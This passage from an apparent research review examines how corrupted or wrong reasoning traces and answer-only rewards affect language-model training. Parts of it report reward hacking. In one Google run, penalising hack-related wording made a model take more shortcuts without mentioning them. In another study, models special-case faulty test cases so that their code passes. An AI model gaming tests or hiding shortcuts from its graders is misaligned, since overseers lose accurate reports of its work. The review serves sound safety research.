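| Operand | A number, to another from the problem or working | 6 × 2 = 12; 2 × 3/2 = 3 |
| Added step | Put in an extra operation | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72; 72 × 3/2 = 108 |
| Forgotten step | Left out an operation | 6 × 2 = 12; 12 × 3 = 36 |

After each change, the program recalculated all the later equations. With the hallucination error, the working ends in 24, and the training example gives either 24 or the correct answer, 18. The third version described earlier keeps the correct working and changes only the answer. The researchers combined these three versions with the six error types, damage to either the first or the last equation, and ten proportions of damaged examples from 10% to 100%. This gave 360 training sets, plus one undamaged set, and they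 fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the 361.

Average accuracy fell steadily from 43.61% to 13.80% as the share of damaged examples rose. The original model solved 21.99% of the problems in a single attempt, so training on fully damaged data was on average worse than no training, even though the trained models had two attempts. The worst set lowered accuracy by 43.57 points, almost to zero.

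The 13.80% is an average over all three versions. If the three versions count equally, their scores add up to 41.4%. Wrong working with a right answer did the least harm, so its score must lie between 13.8% and 41.4%. Even the upper limit is below 43.61%, so wrong working lowered accuracy by somewhere between 2 and 30 points, although every answer in the training data was right.

Unsurprisingly, examples that paired correct working with a wrong answer lowered accuracy the most. Each one trains the model to work out one number and then write down another, and accuracy depends only on the second. A model that learned this habit could score close to zero while still solving most of the problems correctly in its working.

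Damage to the first equation lowered accuracy more than damage to the last. This fits Havrilla and Iyer's earlier finding that errors do more harm when later steps build on them. All six types of error lowered accuracy, but accuracy fell most slowly with hallucinated numbers. This is probably because 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 × 3/2 = 24 still show the right method and correct arithmetic, and the random number differs from one example to the next. The operator error always turns division into multiplication, a false rule that a model can learn.

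### What reinforcement learning restored

The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO on the undamaged GSM8K problems, sampling eight attempts at a time and basing the reward on the final answer. They also tried very small starting sets of three-line examples, each containing a single sum. In the wrong version, all three numbers in the sum were random.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterward |
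|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Damaged GSM8K solutions, worst set | 58.88% |
| 8 correct three-line sums | 60.93% |
| 8 wrong three-line sums | 69.30% |
| Correct three-line sums, best set | 69.82% |

Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model the form of a solution and reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that works. Their results for a model trained without fine-tuning partly support this. The model formatted its solutions badly, and the grading program accepts only answers that come after four hash signs, so some of its solutions may have failed because of their format. Given 32 attempts at each problem, it solved 80.1% of them, less than ten percentage points behind models that had been fine-tuned first.

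These results don't show that wrong sums are better teaching material than correct ones. Models trained on eight wrong sums scored about eight points higher than models trained on eight correct ones, but larger sets of correct sums did as well as the wrong ones, so the low score for eight correct sums may be due to chance. The advantage of wrong sums over full GSM8K solutions may also have nothing to do with the errors. Fine-tuning on thousands of similar solutions may, as the researchers suggest, narrow the range of methods a model tries during reinforcement learning, while eight sums hardly constrain it.

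The study also reports that accuracy before reinforcement learning had almost no correlation with accuracy afterward. This was nearly inevitable for the GSM8K sets because even the worst one ended up within two points of the undamaged set, leaving little variation for the earlier scores to predict.

The more serious problem is that the title claims reinforcement learning restores *reasoning*, but the researchers graded only final answers. A model that has learned to write wrong steps and then the right answer gets the full reward for continuing to do so. In the maze experiments, the model trained on half-swapped traces found many more correct plans after reinforcement learning, but a smaller share of those plans came with valid traces. Still, a one-billion-parameter model probably needs some usable intermediate steps to solve a multi-step word problem, so its reasoning may well have improved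 too. The researchers could have checked this easily, since GSM8K solutions mark each equation in a fixed format and a program could recompute them.

### Traces that end in the wrong answer

Several other studies suggest that developers worry too much about errors in training data. Most of these studies use traces from a model's failed attempts to solve problems. These differ from damaged traces because one slip near the end is enough to make the answer wrong, and everything before it may be sound.

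Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on three kinds of solution to competition problems. It reached 17% accuracy with correct solutions written by people, 19% with a larger model's traces that ended in wrong answers, and 23% with that model's traces that ended in right ones. Average scores over five runs were in the same order (16.2%, 18.3% and 22.3%). On GSM8K, which has easier problems, the figures were 29%, 40% and 38%. Those runs used only 594 examples of each kind because the larger model rarely got these problems wrong. The researchers report the best test score that each model reached during training, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

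They offer two explanations for why wrong-answer traces lead to higher accuracy than correct human solutions. One is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. The student's loss at the start of training was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong-answer traces. Training on the larger model's paraphrases of the human solutions, which kept the same reasoning, raised accuracy from 17% to 20%. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy rose from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% for the larger model's own right-answer traces.

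The other explanation is that wrong-answer traces contain many correct steps. In one GSM8K problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among 4 bags, then one bag tears and half its sugar spills. The trace correctly calculates that each bag holds 6 kilos and that the torn bag has 3 left. Only the last step is wrong, because it counts the three intact bags as 3 kilos each and gives a total of 12 instead of 21.

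The experiment with deliberately flawed traces helps separate the two explanations. The larger model also wrote those traces, and the student's starting loss on them was 0.59, about the same as on the good ones. But their reasoning was wrong throughout. For example, one calculates how many lemons a lemonade recipe needs by multiplying by the square root of 24. After training on only these traces, the student scored 8%, compared with 12% for the untrained model. Familiar wording can make correct steps easier to learn, but it doesn't compensate when the steps are wrong.

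Training on wrong-answer traces also worked poorly for Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to make a target number. The same student scored 36% after training on right-answer traces and 16% after training on wrong-answer ones. In one wrong trace, the target is 57 and the numbers are 50, 42, 63 and 86. The trace includes 63 − 6 = 57 without showing how to make 6, then gives an expression that equals 31. Partial progress is less useful here than in a word problem, because a correct calculation may not help reach the target.

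Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, made a similar comparison using training sets of equal size and five models of up to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics tests, models trained on mathematical traces with wrong answers scored between 4.5 points lower and 2.1 points higher than models trained on traces with right answers. On general reasoning tests, the models trained on wrong answers scored about 10 to 15 points higher. The researchers argue that varied mistakes stop a model from learning narrow shortcuts.

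But many of the wrong-answer traces may not have contained bad reasoning. When the researchers had another model classify the faults in 3,660 mathematics traces, it put 2,599 under "Evaluation System", which suggests the problem was often in how the answer was marked, and only 195 under logical errors. In a set the researchers built from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, almost half of the wrong-answer traces had logical errors. Training on those traces lowered all four Qwen models' scores by 2.3 to 5.0 points on the general reasoning tests, which were the closest to the training data, but raised a Llama model's score by 2.3.

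*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. It trains a model on shortened versions of the model's own traces so that the model writes less. The model scored 50.0% on one mathematics competition and 53.3% on another when trained on all 1,000 traces, but 43.3% and 33.3% when trained on only the 421 traces with right answers. The researchers conclude that the reasoning process can matter more than a correct outcome.

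Each of those competitions has only 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems and six problems. The unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, though this may not matter much, since another model in the study did almost as well with 500 examples as with 1,000. Filtering for right answers removes the hardest problems, which tend to have the longest traces, so the two sets differ in more than correctness. The most serious weakness is that in the study's main results, what appears to be the same model trained on the unfiltered set averages 32.7% on the second competition over 16 attempts per problem. This is about the same as the filtered version's 33.3%, so the six-problem gap looks like luck.

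### Wrong numbers and broken order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, compared two kinds of damage to training traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces in which another model often reconsidered and checked its work. In some versions of the traces they changed the content, such as the digits, and in others they changed the order or selection of the steps. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

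| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| With wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The first half of the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", is well supported. When the researchers shuffled, deleted or replaced steps, they left the final write-up alone, so each example still ended with a sound explanation and the right answer. Yet the model lost everything it would have gained from correct traces, and deleted or replaced steps left it worse than before training. Errors of order also appeared in its own output. After training on shuffled steps, it began more than 92% of its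 responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on steps from other problems, it sometimes introduced a "Case 2" without a Case 1.

The claim that content hardly matters is too strong. Training on traces with wrong answers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, which looks small next to 66.3% but is a third of the 9.6 points gained from correct traces. Even that loss is uncertain, though, because about 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from a single test of 30 problems, on which the model solved 9 instead of 12. The published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), drops the subtitle, and its abstract makes the milder claim that traces with incorrect content still produce significant gains.

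The collapse when 100% of digits are randomised shows that content matters a great deal once none of it is reliable. With 70% randomised, the right digit is still the most common one, as in the additions that Havrilla and Iyer corrupted. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, and the model learns to write random numbers.

Li and colleagues also trained the model on short solutions from a public collection. Its average accuracy fell to 43.8%, far below the 62.0% it reached with long traces in which most of the digits were random. Brevity may not be the only reason, because the short solution they print as an example is also wrong. It requires *n* to be both above 1,000 and at most 100, then ignores the first condition and gives the answer as 100 instead of 901.

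### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how much of the reasoning is wrong. When Chandra and colleagues mixed deliberately flawed traces into the right-answer set, accuracy fell from 23% to 18% with a quarter of the traces flawed, 14% with half and 12% with three quarters. Natural wrong-answer traces are usually much less flawed than these. Their results with wrong-answer traces were about the same as with the quarter-flawed set.

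The effect of an error also depends on whether later steps use the wrong result. Li and colleagues changed digits after the trace was complete, so a wrong number on one line did not alter the calculation on the next. Misra and colleagues recalculated every step after the error. The findings are therefore compatible, even though a large model tolerated thousands of wrong digits and a small model lost accuracy from one error per solution. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* reports a similar pattern for two-step problems, where errors in both steps did much more harm than errors in the second step alone.

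The effect of a model's ability on how easily bad examples mislead it is less simple. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could already solve more than half of the test problems and mainly had to learn a style of working, while OLMo-2-1B solved about a fifth. In an earlier study, however, bad examples hurt the stronger models more, the opposite of what one would expect. *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (Cho, 2024) fine-tuned two generations of Meta's LLaMA models on about 20,000 examples from several subjects. A chatbot had written a true and a false version of each example, and the false versions gave a wrong answer with reasoning that supported it. As the false share rose from 0% to 100%, average accuracy over a range of tests fell from 54.7% to 48.0% for LLaMA 1 and from 57.0% to 45.7% for the stronger LLaMA 2.

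On MMLU, LLaMA 2 fell from 57.5% to 19.7% when all the examples were false, below the 25% that guessing would give. A model can score that low only by using what it knows to avoid the right option. When asked whom to visit when sick, it chose an engineer over a doctor and praised engineers' problem-solving skills. Most of the fall came after the share of false examples passed 75%, where the model still scored 49.3%. The false answers were picked at random from the wrong options, so when 75% of the examples are false, the right option in a four-option question is still given as the answer as often as any single wrong one. Never choosing the right answer is a rule without exceptions only when all the examples are false.

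A capable model can therefore learn correctly despite scattered errors, but it is also quicker to learn a consistent wrong rule. Further training on true examples recovered most, but not all, of LLaMA 2's lost accuracy. Cho made the answers and the explanations false together, so the study can't isolate the harm done by the false explanations.

Training length may explain some of the remaining differences. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when models trained on long traces, their accuracy in other subjects first fell, then recovered and improved. Researchers who stop training early could mistake the dip for lasting damage. The paper also found that low-quality solutions broadly hurt performance in other subjects and that the results depended on the original model's ability.

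Finally, the studies use similar words for different things. The "form" that Misra and colleagues think fine-tuning teaches is mostly layout (the markers, the equations and the place for the answer), and all of their damaged examples kept it. The "structure" that Li and colleagues damaged is the logical order of the steps, which a shuffled trace can lose completely while keeping its layout. This difference makes the two results easier to reconcile, because a model can pick up a layout from eight meaningless sums, but long reasoning with checks and corrections is harder to learn from steps that don't follow from one another.

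Even in simple arithmetic, training on incomplete working can lower accuracy more than training on no working at all. When Havrilla and Iyer randomly deleted about three quarters of the lines from every worked addition, their small model's accuracy fell to 60%. When they deleted all the intermediate lines, accuracy was 91%, because the model then had the consistent task of giving the answer directly. In the maze experiments, too, accuracy was lower when some of the traces were swapped than when all of them were. A swapped maze trace is still one coherent search, whereas Li and colleagues' replacement steps came from many different problems, which may be why their model became worse than it had been before training.

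## What rewarding only the answer does to explanations

In most of the experiments so far, crowdworkers or larger models wrote the wrong explanations, or a program damaged correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes its own explanations, and with an outcome reward, only the final answer determines which ones it learns to repeat.

### How the reward reaches every token

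GRPO, the method used in the maze and GSM8K experiments, has the model write a group of solutions to the same question. Each solution gets a reward *R* of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program then computes how far each reward lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and solutions with a negative advantage less probable. The log probability of a solution is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and the basic method multiplies the whole sum by the advantage. Every token in a solution therefore gets the same weight, regardless of what it contributed to the answer.

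Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the baker's problem and six of them end in 28. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. One of the right attempts contains two errors, 4 × 12 = 46 and 46 − 20 = 28. Training makes that 46 more probable, with the same weight it gives to 48 in a sound attempt. One of the wrong attempts has 4 × 12 = 48 but then writes 48 − 20 = 26, and training makes its correct first step less probable.

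Training reinforces lucky answers most strongly when the question is hard. If only one of the eight attempts is right, its advantage is 2.65, more than four times as large as before. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. So if a model always reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, the reward does nothing to correct that reasoning.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, treats the reward for the solution with 46 as correct if the developer wants right answers, but as a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning.

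### The argument that sound reasoning wins anyway

Wen and colleagues know that some unsound traces get rewarded. They argue that sound traces reach the right answer more often, so training favours them on average.

Let *s* be the share of a model's traces that are sound, *h* the chance that a sound trace reaches the right answer, and *g* the chance that an unsound one does. The mean reward is μ = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*g*. Writing σ for the standard deviation, the average advantages in a large group are

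sound traces: (*h* − μ)/σ = (1 − *s*)(*h* − *g*)/σ

unsound traces: (*g* − μ)/σ = −*s*(*h* − *g*)/σ

If *h* is greater than *g*, sound traces have a positive average advantage and unsound ones a negative one. For example, if 60% of traces are sound, and sound traces reach the right answer 95% of the time and unsound ones 25% of the time, the average advantages are 0.60 and −0.89. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily increases the share of sound traces.

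Their proof requires that the groups be large enough for these averages to be stable and contain both right and wrong answers, and that *h* be greater than *g*. Real groups often have only 8 or 16 attempts, though much of the noise should average out over many questions. The assumption about *h* and *g* is more doubtful. The researchers acknowledge that a model may have learned biases in earlier training that lead to right answers for wrong reasons, and that outcome rewards could then reinforce those biases. They suggest human feedback as one way to correct this.

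Even when the assumption holds, the average can hide a problem, because some unsound traces reach the right answer much more often than others. In this invented example, a "shortcut" is a trace in which the model recalls a memorised answer and writes irrelevant working before it.

| Kind of trace | Share of traces | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 90% | 0.63 |
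| Careless | 40% | 10% | −1.00 |
| Shortcut | 10% | 100% | 0.83 |

Unsound traces as a whole reach the right answer only 28% of the time, so the assumption holds by a wide margin, but training still boosts the shortcut most. As training removes the careless traces, the unsound ones that remain are mostly shortcuts, which are right more often than sound traces, so the assumption fails. The share of sound traces would rise at first and fall later.

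### What Wen and colleagues found

The researchers wanted to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model more accurate on a single attempt, yet the original model often catches up when both get hundreds of attempts. That comparison uses Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Other researchers had concluded that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had.

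Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's extra right answers were lucky. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Two of their five tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer 64% of the time.

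When attempts counted only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, the trained model outperformed the original on both AIME tests at every number of attempts. In one problem, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the original model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, then put the crossing point of the diagonals in the wrong place, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

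The other three tests gave less support. On two, the original model already found sound solutions within a few attempts, so there was little room to improve. On the third, which has many physics questions, the trained model did no better. The clear evidence therefore comes from 60 competition problems and one pair of models, with another model judging the traces.

The researchers also repeated the training themselves to see when the change happened. Among right answers, the share with sound traces began to rise almost immediately, but it rose slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of sound traces.

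Right answers with unsound traces can become more common even as the share of right answers that have sound traces rises. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 95%, and that share rises from 50% to 70%. Right answers with unsound traces then go from 20% of all responses to 28.5%. A developer who trained another model on those responses would have more bad examples than before.

### Tasks that don't need a trace

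Yu and colleagues tested a wider range of problems. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 40 kinds of computer-generated exercise, including geometry, word sorting and matrix puzzles. The reward depended only on the answer. They measured the causal importance and sufficiency of the model's reasoning trace. Causal importance is high if cutting the trace short changes the answer. Sufficiency is high if a reader reaches the same answer from the trace with or without seeing the question.

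Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17, so a developer can't rely on outcome rewards to improve traces. But neither measure fell in a majority of tasks, so these results don't show that outcome rewards generally damage traces. In 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, meaning the answer was nearly settled before the trace began. Tasks that started with poor traces tended to end with them.

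The most extreme case came from futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the squares. The prompt used the placeholder "reasoning process here" to show the model where to put its reasoning. By the end of training, one model wrote only those three words where its reasoning should have been.

If a trace doesn't help produce the answer, a model should learn the task just as well without one. Yu and colleagues tested this by retraining the model on the same tasks to answer immediately. In tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, the models without traces did about as well, and were on average five percentage points more accurate. In tasks where at least one score had ended high, the models with traces were 18 points more accurate.

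Both measures reliably rose in tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points, but sufficiency fell in most tasks with smaller gains. Model size seemed to matter too, since a 7-billion-parameter model generally wrote clearer traces after training, while most of the traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores.

### How both findings can be true

Wen and colleagues tested whether traces were sound, while Yu and colleagues tested whether the model used them and whether a reader could follow them. If a model settled on an answer and then wrote a flawless derivation, the derivation would satisfy the judge in Wen and colleagues' study but have a causal importance near zero in Yu and colleagues'. A clear but mistaken calculation that the model relied on would fail with the judge but have high causal importance.

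The tasks also differed, and the formula for the advantage suggests why this matters. The push toward sound traces depends on *h* − *g*, the success rate of sound traces minus that of unsound ones. If a problem takes a long calculation, an unsound trace will usually spoil the answer, so the gap is large. If the model can do the task without a trace, it will be right whatever it writes, so the gap is small. In the earlier example with 60% sound traces, raising the success rate of unsound traces from 25% to 90% cuts the average advantage of a sound trace from 0.60 to 0.08. When the rates are equal, there is no push. This would also explain why the models trained on swapped maze traces became nearly perfect at mazes without starting to write relevant traces.

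Another experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this explanation. They applied the same training to the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The reward still depended only on the answer, but these problems are hard to solve without working through intermediate steps.

Outcome rewards therefore probably favour sound reasoning on problems that the model can't otherwise solve. This is a narrower claim than the one in the title of Wen and colleagues' paper. The effect is incomplete even on hard mathematics, where most traces still failed the test (a sufficiency of 0.42). A developer can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of task they have. Training a second copy without traces, as Yu and colleagues did, is a more informative check.

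### An accidental penalty at Google

Grading the model's written reasoning as well as its answer is an obvious remedy, but it can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for "reward hacks" accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A reward hack is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

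The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the traces, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was very likely the cause.

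If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%, from 888 to about 801. The 61% fall is in the frequency of certain terms, so the model may often have mentioned a shortcut more briefly or in different words.

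Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Rewarding valid steps differs from penalising a model for admitting to a shortcut, but in both cases the model may be able to improve its score by changing what it writes without changing how it reaches the answer.

### Supervising the steps

Several years before these studies, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome rewards with process supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version learned only from its own solutions that reached the right answer, using the STaR loop described earlier. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which the researchers count as a form of process supervision.

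The researchers also trained two kinds of scoring model. An "answer-trained" scorer learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and a "step-trained" scorer learned from people's judgements of whether the steps so far were correct. The scorers could pick the best of 96 solutions or supply the reward in reinforcement learning. For each system, people then checked 200 solutions that had reached the right answer.

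| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Right answers with a wrong step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Answer-trained scorer | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained scorer | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 3.5% | 14.1% |
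| Reward from answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained scorer | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Human solutions, then reward from answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained scorer | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Human solutions, then reward from step-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The systems in the first two rows were almost equally accurate, but the one trained only on right answers reached nearly twice as many of them through wrong steps. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly calculated 6 masks a day and 12 in all, but explained the last step by saying "there are 2 days in a day".

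The exact error rates are uncertain because the people checking the solutions often disagreed. If two checkers had to agree that a step was wrong, 7.9% of right answers from the system in the first row had a wrong step, compared with 4.8% for the system in the second row, which was trained on human solutions. If one checker was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%. The second system did better either way, but how much better is unclear.

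The most surprising result is that the answer-trained scorer agreed with people's judgements of the steps more often (85% of the time) than with its own training labels (77%), even though those labels didn't mark which steps were wrong. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer. That would explain why using the scorer as a reward left few wrong steps, even without human solutions.

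The researchers warn that this may not work outside mathematics. In mathematics, wrong steps usually lead to a wrong answer, but lucky guesses are common on yes-or-no questions, so a scorer could infer much less about the steps from the final answer.

The main drawback of process supervision is the human work it requires. The step-trained scorer needed 9,856 judgements covering 1,560 solutions, not counting the roughly one-fifth of the data that the researchers discarded because of disagreements or ambiguous problems. A full human solution is also hundreds of tokens long, while an answer is one to four. Accuracy hardly improved, but better traces made it more useful to let the system decline questions. When the system in the fifth row could decline the 30% of questions on which its scorer was least confident, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, a fivefold reduction, compared with about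 threefold for a model trained only on right answers.

Developers can save labour by using a model to judge the steps. But *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such judges can be biased and poorly calibrated, and that the model being trained can learn to exploit their errors. *VeriLogic* (2026) instead rewards formal proofs that a program can check, separately from the reward for the final answer. A right answer with a rejected proof earns no reward for verification. The program is much harder to fool than a model judge, but this method works only if the problem can be put into formal logic. The program also doesn't check every sentence of the accompanying explanation.

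### A few good traces first

Reinforcement learning can favour sound traces only if the model sometimes writes them, so Yu and colleagues first gave the model a few good examples. They chose eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had ended near zero, mostly puzzles with grids or binary numbers. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote solutions as if teaching a student. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on these traces, without the answers, and then trained it with the usual outcome reward.

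| Example traces | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy ended at about 30% without examples and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples, a large improvement for very little data. The larger sets did better than outcome rewards alone on all three measures.

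The method needs a stronger model that can already explain the task, and the student may learn that model's mistakes. The scores don't show whether the traces were correct, since a clear but wrong calculation can do well on both measures. The rise in accuracy doesn't show this either, because Misra and colleagues found that even eight meaningless sums could help a model before reinforcement learning.

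### Adding the trace to the reward

Yu and colleagues also tried to improve traces without any examples, by adding one of their two measures to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + sufficiency

or

reward = outcome reward + causal importance

Each version generally improved both measures, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. In three further runs with the causal importance reward, accuracy rose more slowly at first but again ended up similar.

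Scores on the stricter sufficiency test also rose, so the model was not just repeating the question in its trace. But training on causal importance could discourage useful checking, because extra checking steps lower the score. Neither reward depends on whether the steps are true.

The extra rewards are also expensive. Measuring sufficiency requires another model to read every trace twice. The researchers halved the number of attempts per question to save money, and they could not afford to repeat the sufficiency experiment. They simplified causal importance by cutting each trace at only ten points. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero.

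### Rewarding traces that help another model

A trace can also earn its reward by being useful. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, split the work between two models. A "planner" writes the reasoning, and an "executor", whose parameters stay fixed, reads it and writes the final answer or program. The planner's reward is

reward = ½ × (1 if the executor succeeds, 0 if not) + ½ × quality × uplift

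Quality is a score from 0 to 1 that a separate model assigns to the reasoning without seeing the answer. The researchers trained this model on 6,000 sets of traces, each with one good trace and several versions containing a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation or an unsupported jump. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without it, each measured over three attempts.

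If the executor solves a problem in one of three attempts without a trace and in all three with one, the uplift is 0.67. A trace with a quality of 0.8 then earns 0.77, and a sloppy one with a quality of 0.2 earns 0.57. But if the executor always solves the problem without help, the uplift is zero and both traces earn 0.5. The reward therefore gives no incentive for good reasoning on easy problems, where outcome rewards also encourage it least.

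The researchers compared this with rewarding only the executor's success. On four mathematics tests, average accuracy rose by an additional 4.51 points for a Qwen2.5 model, 1.69 for a Llama model and 0.84 for a newer Qwen model. On four programming tests, the additional gains were between 1.96 and 2.61 points. The largest mathematics gain depends heavily on one test, where accuracy rose from 68.67% to 89.67%. In those runs, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. When they trained the whole Qwen2.5 model, the mathematics gain was 1.78 points.

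Tests on programming suggest that rewarding the quality of reasoning helps only when the reward also counts its usefulness. The Qwen2.5 model scored 54.89% with the full reward and 52.28% with the reward for success alone. When the researchers kept the quality score, which came from another model, but left out the uplift, Qwen2.5 scored 51.55%, slightly worse than with the reward for success alone.

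The main drawback is the extra computation, because the executor has to attempt each problem several times with the trace and several times without it. Accuracy was also lower with five attempts than with three. Better answers are only indirect evidence that the traces became sound, because an executor that can correct the planner's mistakes may succeed with a flawed trace.

### Fine-tuning for faithfulness

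Liu and colleagues aim at faithfulness instead. Their measure of undisclosed dependence takes too much compute to run throughout training, so they used their map of how the steps justify one another to derive fine-tuning objectives that need less compute and improve faithfulness. They report no loss of accuracy. A developer still has to work out the links between the steps, which is harder for a loosely written explanation than for a calculation.

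More faithful explanations wouldn't necessarily contain correct reasoning. If an explanation accurately describes an invalid method that happens to give the right answer, an outcome reward will still reinforce the method.

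## What wrong reasoning teaches when every answer is right

Reasoning in the training data can change how a model behaves without lowering its accuracy on an ordinary test. In one coding experiment, training a model only on correct solutions still made it cheat more often.

### Honest code after reasoning about tests

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, which list inputs and the outputs a program should return for them. One test case in each problem was wrong. For example, one problem asks for the smallest of three numbers, but a test case expects 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails that test. To pass, a program needs a special rule that returns 20 for those inputs. Such a program still gives the right answer for all other numbers, so it would get full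 marks on an accuracy test that used different numbers.

The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and said it would not be rewarded otherwise. Another model, used as a judge, classified 28% of its solutions as special-casing a test. The researchers then sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining hacks. They also checked many of the solutions by hand and removed two or three special-cased ones that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by an honest program.

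They fine-tuned the model on these examples in two ways. One version kept the instruction to pass the tests. The other removed it, so the model learned to write the same reasoning and code in response to an ordinary request. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased less often after training with the instruction and significantly more often after training without it.

The post reports that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much special-casing as ordinary training on only special-cased ones. However, the ordinary training kept the instruction, so the model may have learned to special-case mainly when told to, which makes the comparison less striking. Training on special-cased solutions without the instruction produced the most special-casing.

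The reasoning probably caused the increase. Half of the traces mention test cases, 32% include a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identify one as wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model identified the test as faulty, wrote that it could add a condition to work around it "if required", and then wrote the correct program. But most of the traces look ordinary. In a random sample of ten, the researchers labelled seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

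The problem with these traces is that they include reasoning about satisfying a test case despite its being faulty. This differs from an error like 4 × 12 = 46, because the test case really is faulty. A filter that checks only the final program can't catch such reasoning.

### Why the instruction made a difference

Fine-tuning makes the model's traces more like those in the data. Whether this increases special-casing depends on how the model reasoned before.

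In an invented example, a model aims to pass the tests in 5% of its traces without the instruction and 48% with it. It special-cases in 50% of the traces where it has this aim and 2% of the others. If the researchers keep only honest solutions written under the instruction, the model still aims to pass the tests in 32% of the remaining traces. Suppose training brings the model to the same 32%, but the honest endings also teach it to special-case less often when it has this aim, 30% of the time instead of 50%.

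| | Aims to pass the tests | Special-cases when it has that aim | Special-cases overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no instruction | 5% | 50% | 4.4% |
| Before training, with instruction | 48% | 50% | 25.0% |
| After training | 32% | 30% | 11.0% |

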